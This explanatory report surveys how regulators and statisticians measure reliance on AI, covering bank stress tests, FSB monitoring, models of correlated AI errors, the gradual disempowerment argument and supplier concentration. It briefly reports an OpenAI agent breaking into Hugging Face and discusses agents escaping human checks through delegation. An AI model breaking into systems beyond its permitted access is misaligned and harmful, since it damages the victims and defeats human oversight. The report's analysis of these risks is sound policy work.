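All these tests treated banks one at a time. In the example of identical banks selling the same securities, all of them could have passed if the supervisor assumed that their sales did not affect prices. In June 2023 the Bank of England began an exercise designed to include the effect of such sales on prices, prompted by the rush for cash in 2020 and the gilt crisis of 2022. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, fund managers and clearing houses.

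The Bank described a hypothetical sudden shock to world markets that lasted ten working days, with gilt yields rising sharply. It asked each firm what it would need, what it would sell and whom it would ask for loans. Staff then compared the answers, worked out the effects on prices and the supply of credit, and went back to the firms for a second round. The exercise resembled the mixture of stress test and war game that Haldane had proposed in 2009.

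The Bank published its conclusions in November 2024. The gilt market held up in the exercise, partly because LDI funds had kept much larger reserves since 2022. But the firms' plans conflicted in ways that no firm could have discovered by testing itself. Some funds expected to borrow more cash against their gilts from banks that did not intend to lend it. In the market for sterling corporate bonds, many firms planned to sell at once and few wanted to buy, so trading could have dried up quickly.

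The method has limits. The firms were predicting in calm conditions what they would do in a panic, and they had reasons to please the authority that was asking. The exercise took about a year and a half, while the pension funds in 2022 had days to react. It covered one scenario, and the answers will go out of date as firms change their positions. It could also become harder to run as software makes more of the trading decisions. For this reason, Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, wants stress tests to capture how AI-based decisions interact.

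### The climate exercise

A ten-day shock is a poor model of a danger that grows for decades. The Bank of England came closer to modelling such a danger in 2021, when it asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses from climate change over 30 years under three scenarios. In the first, governments acted early to cut emissions; in the second, they acted late and abruptly; and in the third, they did nothing more. Because the worst physical damage would come after 2050, the Bank moved conditions expected later in the century into the 30-year period.

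The results, from May 2022, were less alarming than many people expected. The banks could absorb the climate losses, which would reduce their yearly profits by about 10 to 15 percent on average, and early action would cost them least. The Bank stressed how uncertain the figures were. Firms with similar customers produced very different estimates, and many lacked basic information, such as which of their borrowers' buildings might flood. The Bank did not use the results to set capital requirements.

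The exercise did get firms to look for that information. It was much less good at measuring danger, mainly because firms had to assume their balance sheets would stay the same for 30 years. This assumption overstated the harm where a bank could stop lending to coal companies as their loans expired, and it ignored any new risks the bank would take on. The models were also built when the world had not warmed much, so no one could check them against the effects of greater warming.

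Anyone testing an economy's reliance on AI over 10 or 20 years would have the same difficulty. If they assumed that organizations' staff and procedures stayed as they are today, they would leave out the gradual loss of skills.

### When a pass means something

An investor can learn something from a bank's pass only if a weak bank would have failed. In 2009, ten of the 19 American banks tested needed more capital, so investors could tell them apart from the other nine. In 2011, the European regulator left a government default and a loss of funding out of its test, so Dexia passed more easily than many banks that survived. A bank can also pass because it expected a test and raised capital beforehand. The fact that every bank passed in 2026 could therefore mean that the banks were strong, that the test was easy, or both.

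Supervisors in 2009 had an advantage because the crisis was already under way, everybody knew that mortgages were the problem, and frightened governments were ready to pay. In calm years nobody knows which scenario matters, and banks press for milder ones. Haldane's "reverse" stress test helps a little, because the bank starts from its own failure and works backward to what could cause it. Anyone willing to do this at Silicon Valley Bank would quickly have found rising interest rates and departing depositors among the possible causes.

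Stress tests have been better at strengthening banks than at finding their weaknesses. Bernanke noted that the largest American banks raised their capital ratio from 5.6 to 11.3 percent between 2008 and 2012. Supervisors required that capital to protect against recessions and falling house prices, but it also helped during the pandemic because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. Organizations that rely on AI have no single reserve of that kind. For example, a hospital that keeps enough radiologists to read its scans by hand is no better prepared for the failure of the system that schedules its operations.

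## How do financial authorities now watch reliance on AI?

Finance has the most developed official monitoring of AI, partly because its regulators already had a duty to look for common exposures and the right to question firms. According to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*, in November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) named four weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on outside suppliers, market correlations (investors' trades moving together), cyber attacks, and model risk (the danger that firms act on models that are wrong or poorly understood). The FSB thought existing rules covered much of this, but asked national authorities to monitor AI more closely.

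### What the authorities collect

Early in 2025 the FSB asked its members how they were monitoring the use of AI in finance. It published the results that October in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI use, mostly through occasional surveys that firms could often decline to answer. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

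The authorities also defined AI differently. Some used the definition in EU law or a similar one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Others had their own, and a few had none. When banks buy a model and adapt it, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own. A supervisor who adds up the replies could therefore miss some of the dependence on suppliers.

The FSB offered a choice of indicators in six areas, including adoption and dependence on suppliers, according to A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors*. Some would measure a weakness directly, and others are proxies, such as job advertisements, patents and mentions of AI in company filings. One of the most frequently updated proxies is a US Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The survey covers the largest financial firms unevenly and does not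 show whether firms use AI for anything important.

Different proxies can also suggest different trends. The Census Bureau's survey showed AI use by American lenders rising sharply in 2025, while patents would have suggested that banks were losing interest. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of their applications had stopped rising about three years before the report.

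Very few authorities had any information on market correlations. A few asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which gathers firms' opinions about what other firms might do.

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run one of the better-known surveys of AI use in finance. In 2024, 75 percent of the roughly 120 firms that replied were using AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17 percent. The three most common model suppliers made up 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73 percent of those named. Firms rated 16 percent of their uses as highly important, and only 2 percent involved fully autonomous decisions. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

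These figures come closer to measuring reliance than user counts do, and they suggest that in 2024 British finance could still have managed without most of its AI. But each firm rated the importance of its own uses. A tool that is minor at every bank could still do serious damage if it made the same mistake at all of them on the same day, and no bank has a reason to include that risk in its rating.

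### Hacking, share prices and suppliers

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the FSB. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) wrote at the end of August about hacking, the price of AI investments, and dependence on a few technology companies. A bank that used no AI could still be hacked by someone who did, and could still lose money on AI shares, though newspapers tend to report all of these topics as "AI risk".

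Bailey called hacking the most immediate concern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as writing that the most advanced models may change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The British finance ministry, the Bank and the FCA had said in May that current models could do better than a skilled human hacker, and do it faster and more cheaply, as reported in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In June, FSB members added that firms could cause new problems by rushing to patch their software.

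His worry about prices was a traditional one. Investors were borrowing more to buy shares while prices were high and optimism about AI was strong, which the FSB thought could make a fall in prices worse. AI developers and cloud companies had also invested in one another, so losses could spread between them.

Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence across the system. Published summaries of the letter closely tie this concern to cyber attacks, because someone who breaks into one supplier may reach many of its customers. Suppliers can also fail without an attack, for example if a developer goes bankrupt after a fall in AI shares, withdraws a model, or releases a faulty new version. Bailey's emphasis on hacking is understandable after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face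 in July, but it could lead officials to protect suppliers from intruders and neglect what banks would do if those suppliers failed.

Bailey wrote again on October 12, before the same ministers met in Bangkok. According to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), he named volatile government bond markets, private credit and AI among the risks, and promised that safe adoption of AI would stay on the FSB's agenda next year. The letter came with a note on how to monitor stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, but on AI the ministers received advice for firms.

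### Twelve practices for firms

The FSB first published the advice as a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on June 10. Practices 1 to 4 cover how a firm's board and managers govern AI, and practices 5 to 10 cover managing risk from a system's development to its use, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard or design them for the dangers of the most advanced models, according to Orrick (2026).

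The GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB to ensure that the practices did not become detailed rules. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that refusing to adopt AI carries risks. Both points have some merit, since detailed rules would go out of date quickly and a bank without AI may be worse at detecting fraud or attacks.

The FSB published the final version on October 15, with stronger advice on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB dropped a line in the draft about treating AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the replacement, which advises firms that agents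 "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

This is sensible microprudential advice, but every bank could follow all twelve practices and still choose the same supplier. More thorough assessments make this more likely, because careful buyers with similar needs tend to agree on the best product.

### Why similar systems might fail together

The European Systemic Risk Board has a committee of outside scientific advisers that looked at this problem in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues summarize the committee's report, which they wrote. They start from five familiar sources of systemic risk: borrowing short to lend long, common exposures, links between institutions, services that nobody else can provide, and debt. They then ask how five features of AI could make each of these worse:

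| Feature of AI | How it could add to systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Concentration and barriers to entry | A few suppliers become hubs for the whole system, and customers find it expensive to leave |
| Uniform models | Firms take similar positions and react to shocks in the same way |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Officials cannot see exposures that run through clients of clients |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Users follow the output without checking, and use AI for tasks it was not designed for |
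| Speed | Trades and withdrawals happen faster and are harder to stop |

Cecchetti and colleagues point out that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. Firms might therefore rely too heavily on a system for years, then all drop it within a week and sell whatever it had recommended. This sudden crash would follow a long, quiet period of growing dependence, as in the credit booms.

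The committee expects that adjusting existing tools will probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient. It would start by recalculating how much capital and ready cash banks need if money can move faster, and it suggests making AI suppliers bear some of the losses their products cause. It admits that AI could change so much that authorities would need a new approach. It also warns that supervisors who depend on commercial AI tools may rely on the industry's assurances, as supervisors did with complex derivatives before 2007.

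The report proposes mechanisms but doesn't measure how strong any of them is. It also cites European data in which banks used AI mainly for customer support, detecting fraud and money laundering, and sorting clients, while asset managers mostly used it to support human decisions. Most of the dangers in the table depend on AI doing more than that.

### A model of common AI use

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put the argument into mathematics. Their market has one risky asset, and each investor tries to estimate what it is worth. An investor who uses AI receives this signal:

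signal = true value + ρ × shared error + √(1 − ρ²) × own error

The number ρ (rho) measures how alike the AI systems are, from 0, where each system makes its own mistakes and these largely cancel out across the market, to 1, where every system makes the same mistake. Meng and Chen assume that human investors make independent errors at least as large as the one the AI systems share. AI can therefore be the better choice for each investor even when more human judgment would make the market safer.

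The model also includes feedback, β (beta). Prices that AI has helped to set can change what the asset is worth, for instance because a company with a high share price can raise money cheaply. AI systems then learn from those prices. Meng and Chen combine these quantities with φ (phi), the share of investors using AI, and λ (lambda), the distance that a given order moves the price:

r = (φ × ρ × β) / λ

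multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)

The multiplier measures how much feedback enlarges a severe loss. Each round of reactions adds a fraction r of the previous round's loss, so if r is 0.25, an initial loss of 10 becomes 10 + 2.5 + 0.6 and so on, for a total of 13.3. Without feedback, r is zero, and similar models make prices more volatile but do not enlarge the loss in this way.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, with r somewhere between 0.15 and 0.35. That would make severe losses 18 to 54 percent larger. If λ stays at 0.47, which puts r in the middle of their range, the formulas give these results:

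| Investors using AI | Similarity of the systems (ρ) | r | A loss of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.6 | 0.13 | 11.4 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.13 | 11.4 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 13.3 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 15.6 |

In this calculation, making the systems half as similar helps exactly as much as halving the number of investors who use them. If that is roughly right, an overseer who counts only users misses an equally important factor, which is how similar the systems are.

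In the full model, λ falls as more investors use AI, because dealers can partly predict orders that come from similar systems. The fall in λ makes the multiplier grow even faster. This step is doubtful. Economists normally treat λ as the inverse of market depth, as Meng and Chen do in their list of symbols, so a lower λ should mean a deeper market that absorbs orders more easily. Elsewhere, however, they describe the same fall as an erosion of depth. The claim that danger accelerates so sharply depends on this step, though the basic multiplier does not.

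In the model, investors then choose whether to adopt AI, and they feel pressure to do what their peers do. A small increase in that pressure can push the market suddenly from a mix of methods to nearly universal use of AI. Human skill in the model also decays when people stop using it. Returning the pressure to its old level is then not enough to bring human judgment back, because fewer people are still good at it. This part of the model is the most relevant to slow reliance because it describes how a series of reasonable choices could become hard to undo. But the result follows partly from the assumption that unused skills decay.

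The estimates are weaker than the theory. They come from 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. The reports show what managers owned but not whether AI chose it. Meng and Chen infer the spread of AI from the growing similarity of portfolios, which index investing could also cause. They find that managers classed as AI users differed from one another about as much in crises as in calm periods, while the others differed 41 percent more in crises. They take this as support for an explanation based on shared signals over one based on debt, but concede that the test is weak because the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

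### Can monitoring remove the risk?

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, argues that monitoring is not enough. It adapts the formula banks use for loans, which calculates expected loss as the chance of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount lent. For an AI agent, the expected harm is the chance of a harmful action times its severity times how far the damage reaches.

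Authorities worry most about large numbers of AI agents running on the same underlying model. Suppose 100 banks each face a 1 percent chance a year that their agent goes badly wrong. If the causes are independent, about one bank a year has trouble, and the others can absorb it. If the cause is a fault in the shared model, no bank has trouble in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 have trouble in the other year. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases. Adding banks that use the same model does not reduce the risk of a joint failure, and neither does giving each bank a backup that runs on it. Software without AI can also fail in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks.

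Nagaraj and Lee next consider irreversible harm that happens before anyone can intervene. If such events occur at an average rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 18 percent, however good the monitoring is. Halving the rate reduces the chance to about 10 percent. They conclude that authorities have to limit shared dependence on any single model in advance. They add that individual firms will do too little to limit it because part of the harm falls on others.

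Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion that review does not help follows almost directly from their assumption that review cannot catch an irreversible action. But banks can undo many mistakes. A payment system can hold large transfers for an hour, and an exchange can cancel obviously wrong trades, which makes some irreversible actions reversible. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and have not calibrated the model to real deployments.

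They also write mainly about monitoring agents while the agents run. Official surveillance has another use, because an authority must know who depends on a model before it can limit that dependence. Their argument is best read as a warning against repeating what happened with the British pension funds, when officials set firm limits only after the crisis. Limits would also have drawbacks, since some banks would have to use a model they thought was worse, and several weaker models might be easier to attack than one good one.

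### Rules for suppliers, and a stress test for AI

The EU has gone furthest in giving financial authorities power over technology suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, and in November 2025 they named 19, including parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations, and fine those that withhold information. The first list contained no company whose main business is developing AI models, though the cloud companies on it sell access to such models.

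Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. In January 2026, a year after the regime took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not named any. The committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and on the FCA to publish practical guidance for firms by the end of the year.

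The FCA still applies its existing rules to AI. On October 19 it published examples of good and poor practice but no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so when problems appeared nobody knew where to report them. The examples are useful to compliance officers, but they cannot show what would happen if many firms' systems failed or sold at once. The Bank of England's second system-wide exercise, which began in December 2025, covers private equity and private credit.

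Such a test would be hard to design. The Bank's first exercise relied on firms' own predictions, and a trading firm may not know what its AI would do in unfamiliar conditions. Supervisors could instead run the AI systems through a simulated crisis and compare what they decide. Unlike surveys, this would measure directly how alike the systems' decisions are, but the results would be out of date once the software was updated.

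In July 2026 Adrian, the IMF's head of financial markets, told central banks that authorities should map dependence on AI across the whole financial system, set minimum standards of resilience for important suppliers, and plan for outages that hit many firms together. He also warned against approving a short list of safe suppliers, because too many firms would then use them. Designation is meant to manage concentration but could increase it in the same way, since a bank may reasonably think that an officially supervised supplier is the safest choice.

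### Using AI to watch

The FSB encourages authorities to use AI in their own monitoring, and Adrian notes that several central banks already use it to spot anomalies. Danielsson and Uthemann think the benefits will be very uneven. They judge whether a task suits AI by asking whether it has enough data, unchanging rules and a clear goal, who has authority to decide, who is responsible for mistakes, and how bad those mistakes could be.

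Microprudential work does well on these criteria because supervisors have records of thousands of banks and millions of loans, the rules are written down, and an examiner can correct a mistaken flag the next day. Macroprudential work does badly because systemic crises are rare and differ from one another in important ways. In a crisis, governments change the rules and even the goals, as they did when they rescued banks in 2008. The decisions depend on politicians and on information that several authorities hold separately, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

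AI systems have become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems since Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in 2023. This weakens their point about data, though Cecchetti and colleagues add that predictions beyond past experience remain untested. The improvement does little to weaken the points about goals and authority. Supervisors might therefore get much better at examining individual banks and mistake this for a better understanding of the whole system, about which they could still learn little. If they bought the same models as the banks, they would also share the banks' errors.

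### What they can and cannot measure

Financial authorities can now estimate, with a delay of a year or more, how many firms use AI, what they use it for, and which suppliers they name most often. This gives them a rough figure for adoption, one of the quantities in Meng and Chen's model. They have hardly any data on similarity, another of those quantities, and researchers so far infer a third, feedback, from prices.

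Authorities also have trouble measuring how much a firm needs its AI. A case study of generative AI in the FSB's 2025 report suggests judging a supplier by how critical its service is, how concentrated the market is, how easily customers could replace the supplier, and how much the supplier matters to the financial system. The report found that firms seemed to be using generative AI for few critical functions so far. But authorities told the FSB that assessing criticality takes a deep understanding of each firm's operations, which surveys alone may not provide. The FSB's summary of what its members monitor does not mention whether a firm's staff could still do the work themselves.

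A bank's ability to replace a supplier is difficult to assess because its plan depends on what another company can and will do. The Bank of England's 2024 exercise showed a similar problem when some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make. Ten banks might each reasonably name the same backup supplier. A financial regulator would have to ask that supplier whether it could take on all ten in one morning, and in most countries the supplier does not have to answer.

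## Can reliance on AI across the whole economy be measured?

Financial regulators can at least ask banks which AI systems they use. In most other industries, no authority is responsible for asking this or working out what would happen if many firms lost the same system at once. Another reason to monitor the whole economy is a danger that could grow even while every AI system worked as intended.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

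Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small adoptions of AI, each sensible for whoever makes it, without any AI system seizing power. They think all three serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the total, so an economy that ignored what people want would lose both its workers and its customers. Governments similarly need taxpayers.

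AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply would remove the second reason. Firms would delegate decisions because their competitors had. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that software was about to take over, making the software harder to do without. As wages shrank, people would matter less as customers, and a government that lived on taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Repairs to one system could also weaken another. For example, state support for people who had lost their incomes would make them more dependent on a government that relied less on them.

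In the milder version of this future, people would grow richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions. National income and profits would look strong throughout, much as bank profits do in a credit boom. In the extreme version, people could no longer afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical examples, and do not estimate how far the process has gone.

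For the economy, *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of national income separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it proposes measuring the share of popular content created by people, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, it proposes tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services, along with the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

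Some of the proposed measures would be hard to interpret. Laws were growing more complicated long before AI, so further complexity is not necessarily a sign of reliance on it. To measure AI's share of income, a statistician would have to decide how much of the income from a report written by a person and a model to credit to the model. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is often no outside reference point. They leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

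### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but historically people have interpreted new technologies, organized for or against them and changed their course. He expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries.

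Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that those who resist will lose out to those who do not. That is plausible for firms in a competitive market. As a small example, five of the 58 business customers interviewed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had dismissed employees who refused to adopt AI, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026). The answer is weaker for voters, who do not go out of business. But if Jedlička is right, the danger remains in a different form, because a long quiet period could end in a sudden political fight over systems that firms could no longer switch off.

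Another objection, made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. A patient relies on a surgeon and still decides whether to have the operation. The paper adds that any measure of human influence involves value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) likewise treats deference to AI as harmful only when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with judgments that are not really their own.

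These objections are good reasons to measure reliance separately from loss of influence. Statisticians can count reliance without settling which forms of influence matter. The figure would be useful even to someone who rejects the disempowerment argument, because heavy reliance also makes an ordinary outage worse. Reliance and loss of influence are still connected. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as an accumulation of local and often rational delegations, and notes that humanity has been resilient because it has many parts that fail in different ways.

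### Five things to measure

A survey that records only whether an organization uses AI would not distinguish an office that tidies its emails with a chatbot from a hospital that has replaced its radiologists with AI. To tell them apart, an overseer would need to know how much each one uses AI, how important the affected decisions are, how well people check the output, how few AI suppliers it has, and how long it would take to return to other methods.

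### How much AI firms use

Statisticians have made the most progress in measuring how much AI is used. The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, each once every 12 weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share reached 24.6 percent in the round that ended on October 4, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

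Other sources give very different answers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with one of workers and one of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) presents figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, based on what its business customers pay AI companies. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had been through the bank's training program.

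| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia that use AI, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
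| Ramp's business customers that pay for an AI product | September 2026 | Over half |
| Owners from the Goldman Sachs program who use AI | August 2026 | 86% |

Most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent probably comes from what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. Allen recommends using the Census figure for the share of firms that have adopted AI, and the executives' figure only as an upper limit on the share of workers with access to it.

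None of these figures measures reliance. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, only 18 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Most firms could probably have managed without AI in early 2026, whatever the adoption rate.

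Measures can also understate reliance on AI. The FRED Blog warns that spending data leave out free tools, AI features inside other software and how intensively people use AI. The Czech Statistical Office found that 31 percent of firms used AI to produce text, code or speech, while only 17 percent paid for cloud tools built on generative AI, according to Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*. Workers also use AI at firms that have not officially adopted it.

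A more basic problem with the Census series is that its question keeps changing. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and after that about AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots both versions. About 12 percent of the largest firms said yes in September 2025 and about 30 percent by the following February, but because the wording changed in between, nobody can tell how much of the rise was real. On October 19, 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The new question explains the change of name, so this change may do little harm. Still, economists needed decades of comparable figures to calculate the credit gap, and this survey has changed its wording twice in a year.

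According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis checked the survey by comparing the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that later did. Late in 2025, just over 20 percent expected to and just over 21 percent reported doing so. In 2023, firms had overestimated their future use. A similar check isn't possible for reliance, because nobody asks firms what they expect to be unable to do without AI.

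### Important decisions and human checks

The Census Bureau added more detailed questions about AI use between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10 percent of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 percent of the firms that used AI did so in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. They used it least in production, distribution and sourcing. Two thirds used it only to help with existing tasks, and 2 percent had cut jobs because of it.

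These answers show which department of a firm uses AI, but not how much depends on the output, which an overseer needs to know. "Strategy" could mean a list of slogans or a decision to close a factory. The direction of change is a little clearer. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs program, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026. The Bank of England asks financial firms to rate how important each use is, but no comparable survey covers the rest of the economy.

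AI developers have records of the work itself, so they can observe things that surveys cannot. Anthropic regularly publishes figures on how people use Claude in its Economic Index. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much of the decision-making users left to Claude, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. To write a blog post, the typical user went back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat products but gave one instruction in Claude Code.

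A figure like this could show human involvement declining month by month, but it has clear limits as a public statistic. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) explained that it produces such ratings by asking Claude about anonymized transcripts, so the model rates its own autonomy. The figures cover one company's users, and the company decides what to publish. They also leave out what happens after the session, such as whether anyone reads a blog post carefully before it goes out.

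AI output gets harder to read carefully as its volume grows. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August, AI agents working with employees logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and an employee who could spare one day a week would read about 40 percent. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. People were therefore still making many of the decisions, but that much waiting gives a company a strong reason to stop asking them.

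Anthropic sells AI and uses far more of it than most firms, so its staff are a poor guide to the average office. Agents elsewhere seem to have less autonomy. TinyFish's *adoption rate is a dashboard metric* cites a study of 306 practitioners in which 68 percent of the agents in regular use took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

Counting approvals would not show whether people check AI's work, because a person can approve something without checking it. The same newsletter cites a review of experiments in which adding a human made the results worse whenever the AI was better than the person. A firm might then reasonably drop the human check and lose the only employee who would have noticed a rare, serious fault. A better measure would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Airport security inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures and records which ones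 the screeners spot. No statistical agency collects anything similar for AI.

### Suppliers, and the fallback they share

Ramp also tracks which AI companies its customers pay. OpenAI led at first but leveled off after 2025, and by autumn 2026 more customers paid Anthropic than any other provider Ramp tracks. Jellyfish, which sells tools for managing programmers, found that nearly a third of the code changes in its data came from Anthropic's products, according to Inc. Russia. A Jellyfish manager said that companies had built their procedures around these products and that switching was difficult and expensive. Jellyfish has an interest in the subject, but the manager's claim matches ordinary experience with business software.

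Counting brand names understates common exposure, since different products may run on the same model or in the same data center. Products from competing developers can also fail together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several models trained on similar data or built in similar ways. A customer's list of suppliers does not show whether their models share these similarities.

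The customers' backup plans can hide another shared weakness. Suppose that ten firms of equal size buy from three AI suppliers. Five use A, three use B and two use C, and all the customers of A and B name C as their fallback. An examiner who reviews one firm at a time will find a sensible plan. C is a sound company, and if it has room for one more customer, it can honestly tell each of the eight firms that it could take them. The plans fail together:

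| Supplier that fails | Firms that move to C | Firms C must serve | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 3.5 times |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2.5 times |
| A and B | 8 | 10 | 5 times |

If A fails and C has room for only one more firm, four firms are left without a supplier. Someone who could see all ten plans might ask three of A's customers to name B as their backup instead. B would then serve six firms and C four, twice as many as usual for each. That is the best possible division, because B and C normally serve five firms between them and would now have to serve ten. Better planning reduces the strain, but the suppliers still need spare capacity to handle the rest.

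The usual index of market concentration would not capture this. It squares each supplier's market share and adds the results, which here gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, regardless of which supplier each firm would fall back on. An overseer would need a list of each firm's supplier and fallback, plus an accurate figure for every supplier's spare capacity. For AI, much of that capacity is specialized computer chips, which a supplier cannot obtain at short notice.

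Recovery times varied widely after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, an insurance company that specializes in outages, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Many of the computers had to be repaired by hand, so they relied on the same repair staff as their fallback. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other American airlines with the same problem were largely back to normal much sooner.

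A market-share survey taken the day before the outage would have made the danger look small, and would not have shown that Delta would recover more slowly than its rivals. CrowdStrike's customers did have the advantage that their pilots, nurses and clerks still knew how to do their jobs once the computers restarted.

### How long a return would take

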